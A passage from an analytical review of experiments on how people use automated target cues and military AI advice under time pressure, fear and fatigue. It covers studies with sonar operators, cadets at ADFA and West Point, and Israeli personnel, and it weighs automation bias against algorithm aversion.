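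Hollands told Motherboard that people who knew about the system's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whichever way it was biased. The information evidently changed how people used the aid, but this does not show that it corrected their reliance on it. If an aid tends to label people as soldiers, someone who knows this could sensibly give less weight to that label, whereas agreeing with the aid more often would add to its errors. To distinguish these responses, researchers need to compare the shift in people's decisions with the shift that the aid's accuracy would justify.

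Telling people exactly how accurate the marks are may work better than a general warning. Warden's students knew that the cues might be wrong and still followed most of the wrong arrows. But Hua and colleagues' participants knew exactly how accurate the face-matching system was and still rejected many of its correct answers. Knowing the average accuracy also doesn't help people recognise which mark is wrong, and a figure measured on a test range would overstate how accurate the marks are on a street.

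### Showing uncertainty for each target

An aid could instead show how sure it is about each target. See and colleagues describe experiments by Entin and colleagues in which an aid gave either the closest match for an object, the closest match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. People detected targets best with the three matches when the aid was accurate, but did worst with them when it marked many non-targets. Most participants said they would prefer one match with a confidence rating when time was short. In a follow-up with that display, people were more accurate than without an aid but took about 25% longer, perhaps because they had to call up the extra information.

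Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, showed uncertainty continuously in the checkpoint task. Every approaching soldier had a box around them. In two of the three conditions, a display above the box showed an estimate of how likely the soldier was to be an enemy. One condition used a bar that filled up. The other used a row of ten dots, because people often understand "7 out of 10" better than "70%". The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the soldier came closer.

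The researchers expected both displays to make decisions more accurate, and the dots to work best. In the 29 soldiers they analysed, neither display clearly reduced errors overall. The displays did seem to change how cautious people were about one group of targets, soldiers in a pure camouflage pattern who started 75 metres away:

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
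|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, participants seem to have said "enemy" sparingly, so their "enemy" answers were more often right. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. The caution disappeared with either display, which they interpret as greater trust in the machine when a target is hard to see. Participants remained cautious about soldiers who started closer, with or without the displays.

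With the displays, "enemy" answers about distant soldiers were wrong roughly twice as often, and "friendly" answers were no more accurate. The estimates are imprecise (the 18% could plausibly be anything from 6% to 34%), so the increase in errors may be smaller than it looks. One possible reason for the increase is that participants answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when the machine's estimate for a distant soldier was still at its least accurate. A display that becomes more accurate over time is poorly suited to someone who has to act at once, unless it also makes clear that waiting would help.

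### How much time people had

Most of these experiments put little or no time pressure on people. Monfort's participants could search each picture for as long as they liked, and took 11.8 seconds on average. The people searching radar images worked at their own pace, and Warden and colleagues describe no deadline for finding the toy. In the 2022 checkpoint experiment, the soldier took 16 to 22 seconds to reach the line where the trial ended. Only the live-fire trial and the 2024 checkpoint experiment were meant to hurry people, and neither compared hurried and unhurried decisions with the same aid.

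The two checkpoint experiments allow a rough comparison. In the second, the researchers encouraged speed by awarding points and by adding a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. Average decision time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3, and errors rose where there was something to see:

| Share of the correct camouflage pattern | Errors in 2022 (15.7 s on average) | Errors in 2024 (3.3 s on average) |
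|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 27% |
| 65% | 12% | 30% |
| 51% | 50% | 48% |

This pattern would be expected if haste made people stop gathering evidence too early. With the 51% patterns there was almost no evidence to gather, so they lost nothing by answering quickly. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the second experiment also had different soldiers, a harder window task and shorter starting distances, and a programming error delayed responses to distant targets by about a second.

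Participants in the faster experiment were not more inclined to shoot. They called 34% of the soldiers in pure patterns enemies, although half of those soldiers were enemies, whereas participants in the slower experiment had leaned towards "enemy" overall. Time pressure may have made participants worse at telling friend from enemy without making them more aggressive, though the points could also have influenced which mistake they preferred to risk.

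## Fear and fatigue, with and without automated cues

A crew can be frightened or exhausted even when it has plenty of time. Most of the experiments so far hurried people or kept them busy, but did not scare them or keep them awake. Researchers have studied fear mainly in people who had no help from a machine in deciding whether to shoot. They have studied fatigue both with and without such help.

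### Fear of being hit

Fear made experienced police officers shoot more surrendering suspects in a video test. In *Shoot or don't shoot*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) showed 36 officers life-size videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands. Each officer took the test twice, once with a cannon that fired small plastic pellets at their legs when a suspect had a gun, and once knowing the cannon was off. The pellets hit each officer five to seven times, according to Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the study.

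With the cannon on, officers shot about 18% of the surrendering suspects, compared with about 12% when it was off. They also fired slightly sooner at armed suspects, after 0.47 seconds instead of 0.49. In both versions, the wrong shots came about a tenth of a second earlier than the correct ones, so officers probably fired them before they could see whether the suspect had a gun. The accumulation model can explain this if the starting point varies between suspects, and officers fire wrongly mainly when they start very close to "threat".

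Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, which showed almost no change in where they looked or for how long. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues conclude that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of a threat and less on what they saw. But the suspects appeared so suddenly that the officers had little time to look anywhere else. Fear might still change where people look when they have more time. This would matter because studies of police shooting decisions consistently link accuracy to quick and precise looking, according to the review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*.

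Fear may not be the whole explanation either. Only armed suspects could hurt the officers, so turning on the cannon made the consequences of a miss worse but didn't change those of a false alarm. By the formula for the best criterion, even a calm officer should have been more willing to shoot. The same is true on a real street, where only an armed man can kill the gunner.

Fear may also affect firing more than judgement. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electric one. When officers actually fired, they shot earlier at the man with the electric knife, but the type of knife did not affect their timing when they only said aloud when they would shoot. The threat never changed their estimates of his distance. If vehicle crews are similar, fear would affect the gunner's firing more than the commander's spoken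 order.

### Fear of a shock

The threat of electric shock did not make US soldiers more ready to shoot, Julie Cantelon and her colleagues report in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, the experiment with clear and unclear camouflage patterns. On two mornings, 79 soldiers wore a belt around the torso while virtual soldiers walked towards them. The belt gave them a shock after every mistake on one morning and only vibrated on the other.

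| Camouflage pattern | Belt | Enemies shot | Friends shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Shock | 82% | 12% |
| Clear | Vibration | 64% | 11% |
| Unclear | Shock | 77% | 27% |
| Unclear | Vibration | 81% | 29% |

Participants shot nearly the same share of friendly soldiers with both belts. Across all patterns, sensitivity (d′) was 1.4 under threat of shock and 1.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.064). But each participant judged only 15 soldiers per morning, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change in sensitivity or criterion.

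The threat did make the soldiers' hearts beat faster during the shooting task (90 beats per minute compared with 83). They also fired at enemies from about 5% further away, which means they decided sooner, but this difference did not appear as an overall effect when the researchers analysed the clear and unclear patterns separately.

Their confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, though they were no less accurate. This could affect how people use an aid, because in the face-matching experiment, people who felt unsure were much more likely to switch to the machine's answer. A frightened gunner who doubts a sound judgement might likewise abandon it for a false mark. Neither the police nor the soldiers had an aid, so their results can't show whether this happens.

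### Why the two results differ

The punishments may explain much of the difference. The soldiers got a shock for shooting a friend as well as for missing an enemy, so the threat gave them no reason to prefer one mistake to the other. The police officers had a reason to fear armed suspects in particular. Cantelon and colleagues mention an earlier study in which many participants said they had shot at every target because they thought it made them less likely to be "shot".

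The soldiers also had time to watch a figure approach, whereas the police officers decided in about half a second. If fear moves the starting point towards "threat", it should affect quick decisions most, as a briefing does. An earlier US Army experiment is consistent with this. In *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress*, pairs of figures appeared for only two seconds, and participants had to shoot any that held a pistol. Cantelon and colleagues cite it among the studies in which people under threat of shock hit more enemies but also shot more friends. None of these experiments varied both the threat and the viewing time, so this explanation is untested.

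In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, people faced an opponent who drew either a gun or a phone. In both of the paper's studies, they shot armed opponents faster and more accurately under threat of shock. They also wrongly shot more of the opponents with phones, but only in the second, larger study. This increase in wrong shots therefore seems to be real but easy to miss in small experiments.

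Cantelon and colleagues suggest that their shocks may have been too predictable to frighten people much, because a participant who was sure of an answer could expect no shock. They also point out that some earlier studies compared shocks with no feedback, whereas their participants felt a vibration after each mistake. Experience probably doesn't explain the difference, because the police officers had served about 15 years on average and the soldiers less than three, and a meta-analysis cited in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* found that longer service reduces the harm stress does to shooting.

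### Tired observers without an aid

Lack of sleep can impair the kind of quick judgement that soldiers need to identify a target. UT Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making, study shows* (2009) describes an experiment in which 49 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, sorted items by combining several features at once, without working through a rule. All of them did the task twice, 24 hours apart, and 21 of them went without sleep in between. The rested cadets improved, while the sleepless ones got worse.

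*Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* reports that mental fatigue can have a similar effect without any loss of sleep. In that study, soldiers fired carbines from a foxhole at silhouettes 25 to 100 metres away. The researchers used the same dull digit task as Helton's group to tire them, and a 49-minute documentary about trains as the comparison. Burke's small experiment with a demanding video game found no such effect.

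Lost sleep harms simple watching more than it harms complex work. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, lists a study of 22 US Marines who did worse at a visual watch-keeping task after a night with three hours for sleep. In another study, 24 naval aviation trainees had more lapses of attention after one night with four hours in bed, and still had more after four such nights. In a meta-analysis by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, who later wrote *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, sleep loss did about three times as much harm at night as by day.

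A crew may therefore be most at risk before anything happens, for example while watching an empty street at four in the morning. An automated cue should also help most at such times, since it can alert a drowsy gunner to something the gunner would otherwise miss.

### Tired sonar operators with a cue

The fullest test of a target cue with tired military operators was a desk task with no deadline for each decision. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The operators scrolled through sonar images, drew a box around each suspicious object, chose its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each session had five targets of the most important type and five of other types, among rocks, fish traps and wrecks.

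The aid drew a dashed circle around objects that might be the main type of target. Operators clicked to accept or reject each circle, then labelled the object themselves. The aid found many of the targets but also circled harmless objects. The researchers kept its error rates the same in every session but withheld the figures for security reasons.

The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours without naps, caffeine, nicotine or alcohol. They did the task at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, with up to three hours for each session. Each operator worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and had it in the other three. A model estimated their alertness from movements recorded by a wristband, using a scale of 0 to 100 on which scores below 70 indicate impairment.

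| With the aid | Rested (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness | 83 to 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct circles rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Time taken | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

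Tired operators found as many targets as rested ones. Smith and colleagues credit the operators' expertise and practice. The aid was probably not the reason, because rested operators also found 79% without it, and in an earlier study by the same team, tired operators kept up their performance with no aid. Tired operators never worked without the aid in this study, so Smith and colleagues could not test whether it helped with fatigue. Their scoring may also have hidden a small benefit, since a target in an aided session counted as found only if the operator had accepted any correct circle around it.

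With the aid, the false alarm rate was 82% when operators were rested and 73% when they were tired. These rates greatly overstate how often operators mistook harmless objects for targets, because the calculation left out the harmless objects they scrolled past. Labelling a rock as a target counted as a false alarm, but scrolling past it did not count as a correct rejection. An operator made a correct rejection only by correctly labelling a target of another type or by rejecting a wrong circle.

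By the end of the night, operators' confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their confidence in correct reports stayed at about 3.6, but their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. If one correct report and one false alarm were picked at random, a rested operator would have been more confident in the correct report about 75% of the time, and an operator at the end of the night about 70% of the time (counting ties as half). The drop is modest, but navies use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. In a vehicle, a tired gunner who is more confident in a mistaken report may also persuade the commander to believe it.

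Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change how people used the aid. This is well supported for correct circles, where the data favoured "no change" by almost 10 to 1. For wrong circles, the ratio was 1.01 to 1, which favours neither answer, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether tired people accept more false cues.

Fatigue and practice also increased together, because everyone did the tired sessions last. Trust may have fallen because operators had seen more wrong circles, not because they were sleepy. The researchers argue against this because ratings of familiarity with the aid stayed the same, but a person can learn that a machine makes mistakes without feeling more familiar with it. Operators who trusted the aid less did not reject more of its correct circles, so ratings of trust were a poor guide to what people did, as in the tank-crew simulator.

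### Whether tired people check less

In experiments with a simulated life-support system, tired people checked the automation more, although many writers assume that tired people stop checking machines. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has usually been reliable, they have several tasks to do and their shift is ending. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists fatigue among the factors that worsen over-reliance.

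In one of these, 32 engineering students repaired faults in the system with an aid that diagnosed the faults. They worked one session by day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. At night they spent longer checking each diagnosis (22.7 seconds compared with 19.6) and looked at more of the relevant readings (97% compared with 92%). Late in the second session, the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. Of the 16 students who received it by day, 7 followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who received it at night. The extra care at night slowed the students' responses to a side task.

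Clegg and colleagues used the same simulator to test whether the time of day has this effect without lost sleep. They tested 49 people at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The early group checked the system's readings more often, and took more steps to verify the aid's diagnosis when it was wrong than when it had been right. The afternoon group made no such distinction. But the early group did not reliably do better. When the aid was first wrong, only 17% of repair attempts were correct on average, and the groups did not differ significantly.

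Training may explain why checking helped in one experiment and not in the other. The engineering students had practised for four hours and passed a test before they began, while Clegg's participants had about an hour to learn the simulator. Checking more readings helps little if the person can't interpret them. Similarly, a tired gunner who looks again at a man the system has marked will gain little if the thermal image is too poor to show what the man is holding.

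Checking the aid in the simulator took about 20 seconds, so these results apply better to a crew on a long watch than to a gunner who sees a target for three seconds. The volunteers also knew that the aid could be wrong, and checking it was part of their main task, whereas at the end of a hospital shift it may be one of many chores.

Tired people neglect whatever seems least important. In a different task, Clegg and colleagues had people steer a cursor, manage fuel, answer radio calls and watch for a red light. At 5 a.m. they noticed 64% of the red lights, compared with 85% at 5 p.m., and the drop appeared only when steering was difficult. With the life-support system, where a prominent alarm signaled each fault, both groups reacted after about 7 seconds. A cue can therefore help a tired observer notice what it marks, but it doesn't keep them from missing other things.

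In *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*, Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011) had 60 people run a highly automated simulated plant in quiet and in noise. Participants could choose how much of the work to automate, and they automated more of it in noise, which partly explains why the noise did less harm to their work. Delegating work is a different kind of dependence from accepting a wrong diagnosis, and someone who delegates more may have more time to check. Similarly, a crew might let software search the street but still decide for itself who is a threat.

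### From the laboratory to combat

Researchers can't ethically frighten people as much as combat does. Cantelon's participants tried increasingly strong shocks beforehand until they did not want to go higher, and the experimenters normally used the level below that. After the shock session, their average anxiety score was 33 on a scale from 20 to 80, which counts as little or no anxiety. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues acknowledge that their cannon caused only modest anxiety compared with a real armed encounter. Their officers were also less anxious by temperament than the general population.

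Stronger stress might have different effects, not just larger ones. A student can make up for one night of missed sleep by trying harder, but a soldier in the second week of an operation may be too exhausted to do the same. The extra checking seen in the simulator could then give way to the carelessness that medical writers describe.

Exercises with live opponents come closer to combat. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 people with training ammunition each faced three role players before a close-combat exercise. All 24 fired at the armed attacker. Six also fired at an aggressive unarmed man and two at a passive one, although both men had instructions to obey any command. The study had no calm version for comparison, so these errors can't be attributed to stress alone.

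Field studies of exhausted troops face the same difficulty on a larger scale because, as Cantelon and colleagues note, sleep loss in the field comes with heat, thirst, hard physical work and danger. Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea* describes a study of sailors working a reversed schedule. The researchers found that fatigue was a major problem for many, but cautioned that light, health, working conditions and combat stress might have contributed. They compared hours of sleep and predicted effectiveness rather than counts of mistakes.

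Such studies can show how tired people become on real operations, and so whether a single night awake simulates that fatigue realistically. They could also test an aid without having to separate fear from fatigue. At the end of a long exercise, researchers could give target cues to a randomly chosen half of the exhausted crews, then count the misses and false alarms in both halves. The sonar experiment lacked this comparison between tired people with a cue and equally tired people without one.

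## Experiments with soldiers and cadets using AI advice

Three studies published in 2026 tested how cadets and serving personnel respond to targeting advice from a machine, and all three concluded that they follow it less than critics expect. Legal scholars often fear that soldiers will approve such advice without much thought. The evidence is valuable because most experiments on haste and machine advice used students or online volunteers. However, none of the three studies was designed to compare hurried with unhurried decisions, and some of their main conclusions depend on how the researchers counted responses.

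### Australian cadets at a remote weapon

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the work of a vehicle gunner. Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner in a protected shelter who operates a remote weapon through a screen and covers colleagues on foot 500 metres away. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached a colleague and produced an object. In one series, the stranger wore military or civilian clothes and had a rifle or a camera. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman with a gun or a phone.

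The cadets aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent, so the correct decision was to shoot a stranger who produced a weapon and to hold fire otherwise.

The researchers added text labels that imitated a commercial target recognition system. A third of all the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong labels and a third had none. Each cadet judged 12 clips. After testing 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the labels had made no difference because the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27.

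| Labels | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

(The researchers attribute these figures to the camera-and-rifle clips alone, but they average to the overall rates for both series, so they almost certainly cover all the clips.)

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, but the results don't rule out a useful one. Each figure in the table represents about 216 decisions in the first round and 108 in the second, so correct labels could plausibly have made cadets 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate than wrong ones without the experiment detecting it.

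Cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. Half of the labels they saw were wrong, and a label that is wrong as often as it is right says nothing about whether someone is armed. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. The briefing had also warned them that labels could be wrong, as the same team explains in a journal article, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

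Dobos and colleagues argue that optimists and pessimists about military AI share an untested assumption that soldiers will take the machine's output into account. They are right that it needs testing, but the experiment is only weak evidence against it, because cadets who disregard worthless labels may still pay attention to good ones.

The cadets' accounts of how the labels affected them did not match their decisions. The share who said that wrong labels had affected their decisions negatively rose from 34% with clear footage to 45% with blurred footage, and the share who said that correct labels had helped rose from 29% to 38%. Yet with blurred footage, they decided correctly slightly more often when the labels were wrong than when they were correct. They may have felt the labels' influence without acting on it, or the experiment may have been too small to show the effect.

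### Whether the cadets hesitated to fire

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that with clear footage, cadets decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Their own statistical model implies the opposite for the clips with the camera:

| Footage | Shot the person with the rifle | Shot the person with the camera |
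|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 68% |
| Blurred | 87% | 80% |

These estimates are for a person in military clothing with a wrong label, but the model implies that most cadets shot the person with the camera whatever the clothing or label. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers will meet unfamiliar objects in real operations. In signal detection terms, cadets were worse at telling a camera from a rifle when the footage was blurred (d′ fell from about 1.1 to 0.3), and they remained strongly inclined to shoot (c stayed at about −1.0).

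The 96.1% is probably the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and the 68.9% the share of decisions to shoot that were correct. If half of the clips showed weapons and the researchers' reading were right, the overall accuracy would be midway between the two figures, at 82.5%. It was 77.6%. If s is the share of clips in which cadets shot, the alternative reading gives

96.1% × (1 − s) + 68.9% × s = 77.6%, so s = 0.68

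This matches the shooting rate that the statistical model implies. The cadets therefore shot in about two thirds of the clips, although only half of the people were armed. About three in ten of their shots were at unarmed people. The same calculation gives a shooting rate of 72% for the blurred footage.

The researchers suggest that the cadets ignored the labels because they were confident in what they saw. But the cadets were also confident when they were wrong. In the camera-and-rifle clips, they decided correctly 61% of the time with clear footage and 49% with blurred footage, which is no better than guessing. The researchers propose using labels that are right 80% of the time in future tests. Cadets who followed such labels would have made far fewer mistakes in these clips, so ignoring the labels did not show good judgement.

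Several cadets said that the clips felt slow and gave them no sense of urgency, even though the stranger produced the object only in the last part of a clip, which left them less than 20 seconds to judge it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that cadets might have relied more on the labels if they had had less time, and they recommend tests with tighter time limits.

### Aircraft identification at West Point

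The second study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did have time limits. It tested 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. The civilians came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After practising on five aircraft without a time limit, they judged five easier and five harder ones, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds. In most trials, they then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

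They also told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6%), and whether the adviser was human made little difference. Civilians paid little attention to either fact. A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Cadets seem to have relied on the adviser according to what they were told about it, which is sensible, although the "well-tested" advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others.

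| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

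The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The rates of 8.3% and 18.2% describe automation bias better. On either measure, cadets changed correct answers to follow wrong advice about half as often as civilians did.

### What counts as aversion

The "aversion" figures are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as aversion if the AI's advice was right and the participant did not switch, but people whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. The paper describes including only advice that contradicted the first answer, but judging by the number of trials, the researchers do not seem to have done so here. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in 44% of trials, there would be about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the table lists 516. The civilians'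 total fits the same calculation.

As a rough estimate, if half of the advice was right, cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials, and the 229 cases of "aversion" would be 89% of them. If their first answers were right as often as in practice, about 199 of those 229 cases were agreement with the AI. That would leave about 30 real rejections out of 59 chances to reject correct advice, or roughly half. The same calculation for civilians gives about 304 rejections out of 382 chances, or 80%.

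These estimates would change a lot if slightly more or less than half of the advice was right, or if the time limit made first answers less accurate than in practice. But they show that cadets and civilians could have treated correct advice very differently and still had almost the same "aversion" rate. The paper's conclusion that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias has the same flaw. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

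### What explains the cadets' advantage

The civilians' practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested machine, so some of what looks like automation bias among civilians may have been reasonable. The gap between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a crude measure of each person's skill.

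Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more discerning, but say they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. The researchers argue that the time gap matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to tools that became available during those years.

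The cadets' knowledge of AI does not convincingly explain the results either. Cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, and civilians scored 0.25, but in the model this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' attitudes fit the results better. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians agreed. However, cadets were more positive about AI's potential uses.

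According to Defense One (2026), the researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty output. The experiment could not show this, because cadets and civilians worked under the same time limits and nobody did the task without one. A round's difficulty depended on both its time limit and its hidden features, so their effects can't be separated. The results on wrong advice come only from the easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder ones because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice, a problem gunners often have when a man is half hidden.

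### Israeli personnel and machine intelligence

The largest of the three studies tested serving personnel with a copy of a real targeting system. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and his colleagues Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read intelligence about a possible target and decided whether to approve a strike. The intelligence came from either an AI system or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

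Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed this difference and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), presents the main result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

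The comparison does not establish that interpretation. Approving fewer strikes when a machine recommends them is aversion only if the machine's targets are at least as sound as those of human officers. If the machine makes more mistakes, the extra caution is justified, and it matters most where many civilians would die.

Officers may still be rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations even if they approve them less often than recommendations from people. If they approved 90% of strikes recommended by people and 80% of those recommended by a machine, they would prefer human advice but still accept most of the machine's recommendations. To find out whether officers approve too many strikes, researchers would have to include recommendations known to be unsound and measure how often officers approve them.

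The finding about fuller information raises a similar question. The abstract describes the added information as "explainable AI" features and credits them with more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's recommendations. A reader who commented on the Schneier post says that the second experiment showed participants three points of source data for each target. Such details could help an officer recognise a bad recommendation, or they could just make every recommendation more persuasive. Suppose that a machine recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not:

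| Information shown | Sound strikes approved | Unsound strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that makes officers readier to approve | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Explanation that helps officers tell good from bad | 62 | 8 | 70 |

In this invented example, both explanations raise approvals from 60 to 70. The first lowers the officers' criterion and leads to two more unsound strikes, while the second improves their sensitivity and prevents four. An experiment that records only the number of approvals can't distinguish these effects. Even a helpful explanation might not protect hurried officers, since greater transparency did not offset the short deadline in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment.

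### The dispute over rubber-stamping

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) present the legal scholars' argument that it is a mistake to see these systems as harmless tools that merely assist people. Their main example is the reported Israeli use of AI to find and nominate targets since October 2023. In their view, cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight so much that people have no meaningful part in decisions for which the law requires human judgement. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, operators' time, knowledge and biases have been central to the legal debate over how to verify such targets.

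Shereshevsky replies that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming accepted wisdom without evidence. He says they overlook research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high. Anecdotes from military trials also describe this reluctance. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* recounts that one pilot testing an AI assistant in a fighter jet switched it off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

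The two sides also disagree about what happened in Gaza. Press reports described operators who took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target suggested by Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they say Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders required. If so, the people who set the rules were responsible for the risk, and testing individual operators for automation bias would not reveal it.

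A reader of the Schneier post suggests that experiments and wartime reports might also differ because the Israeli participants knew researchers were studying them and may have been more careful as a result. In an experiment, a person can also consider each case without a queue of other cases waiting.

The experiments count against the claim that military personnel will always defer to a machine. They are much weaker evidence against Dorsey and Bo's argument, which concerns speed as well as bias. An officer who carefully examines a single recommendation in a survey might still approve the fiftieth of the day almost without reading it.

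### When the machine is faster than the check

Shereshevsky considers speed and scale more dangerous than automation bias. He and the law scholar Yuval Shany argue that armies have often shown restraint partly because they could not find or attack every lawful target. In his illustration, a human team finds 100 targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. Even if all those targets were lawful, an army could cause far more destruction than before.

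The same numbers show how a large number of targets can create time pressure even when nobody has set a deadline for any single decision. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 50 targets would finish in 17 minutes. Spending an hour on each would take more than six eight-hour days, and another 50 targets would arrive every day. Unless the army adds staff or rejects targets unexamined, it must spend less time on each check.

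The US Air Force has measured the speed of such software in a series of trials called DASH. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that in an early trial, software tools cut a team's average decision time to about a seventh, and the software made about as many errors as people did. In the second trial, in 2025, software had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. According to The War Zone, it produced ten plans in about 8 seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three.

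Some of the software's plans were unworkable, for example because they called for an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The US Department of War says the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Nellis Air Force Base reports that in the third trial, the best software produced plans in under a minute and 97% of them were valid, while human planners took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were valid.

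If the best software is that much better than people at this task, planners would be right to depend on it heavily. But the results measure the quality of the plans, not how well people caught the bad ones. If the software produces ten plans in 8 seconds, seven of them valid, and each plan takes a minute to check, people need 10 minutes to check them all. A commander under pressure to use the machine's speed will be tempted to skip much of that work. A vehicle crew faces a smaller version of this problem when software marks a whole street of people at once.

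### Training aircrew to check proposals

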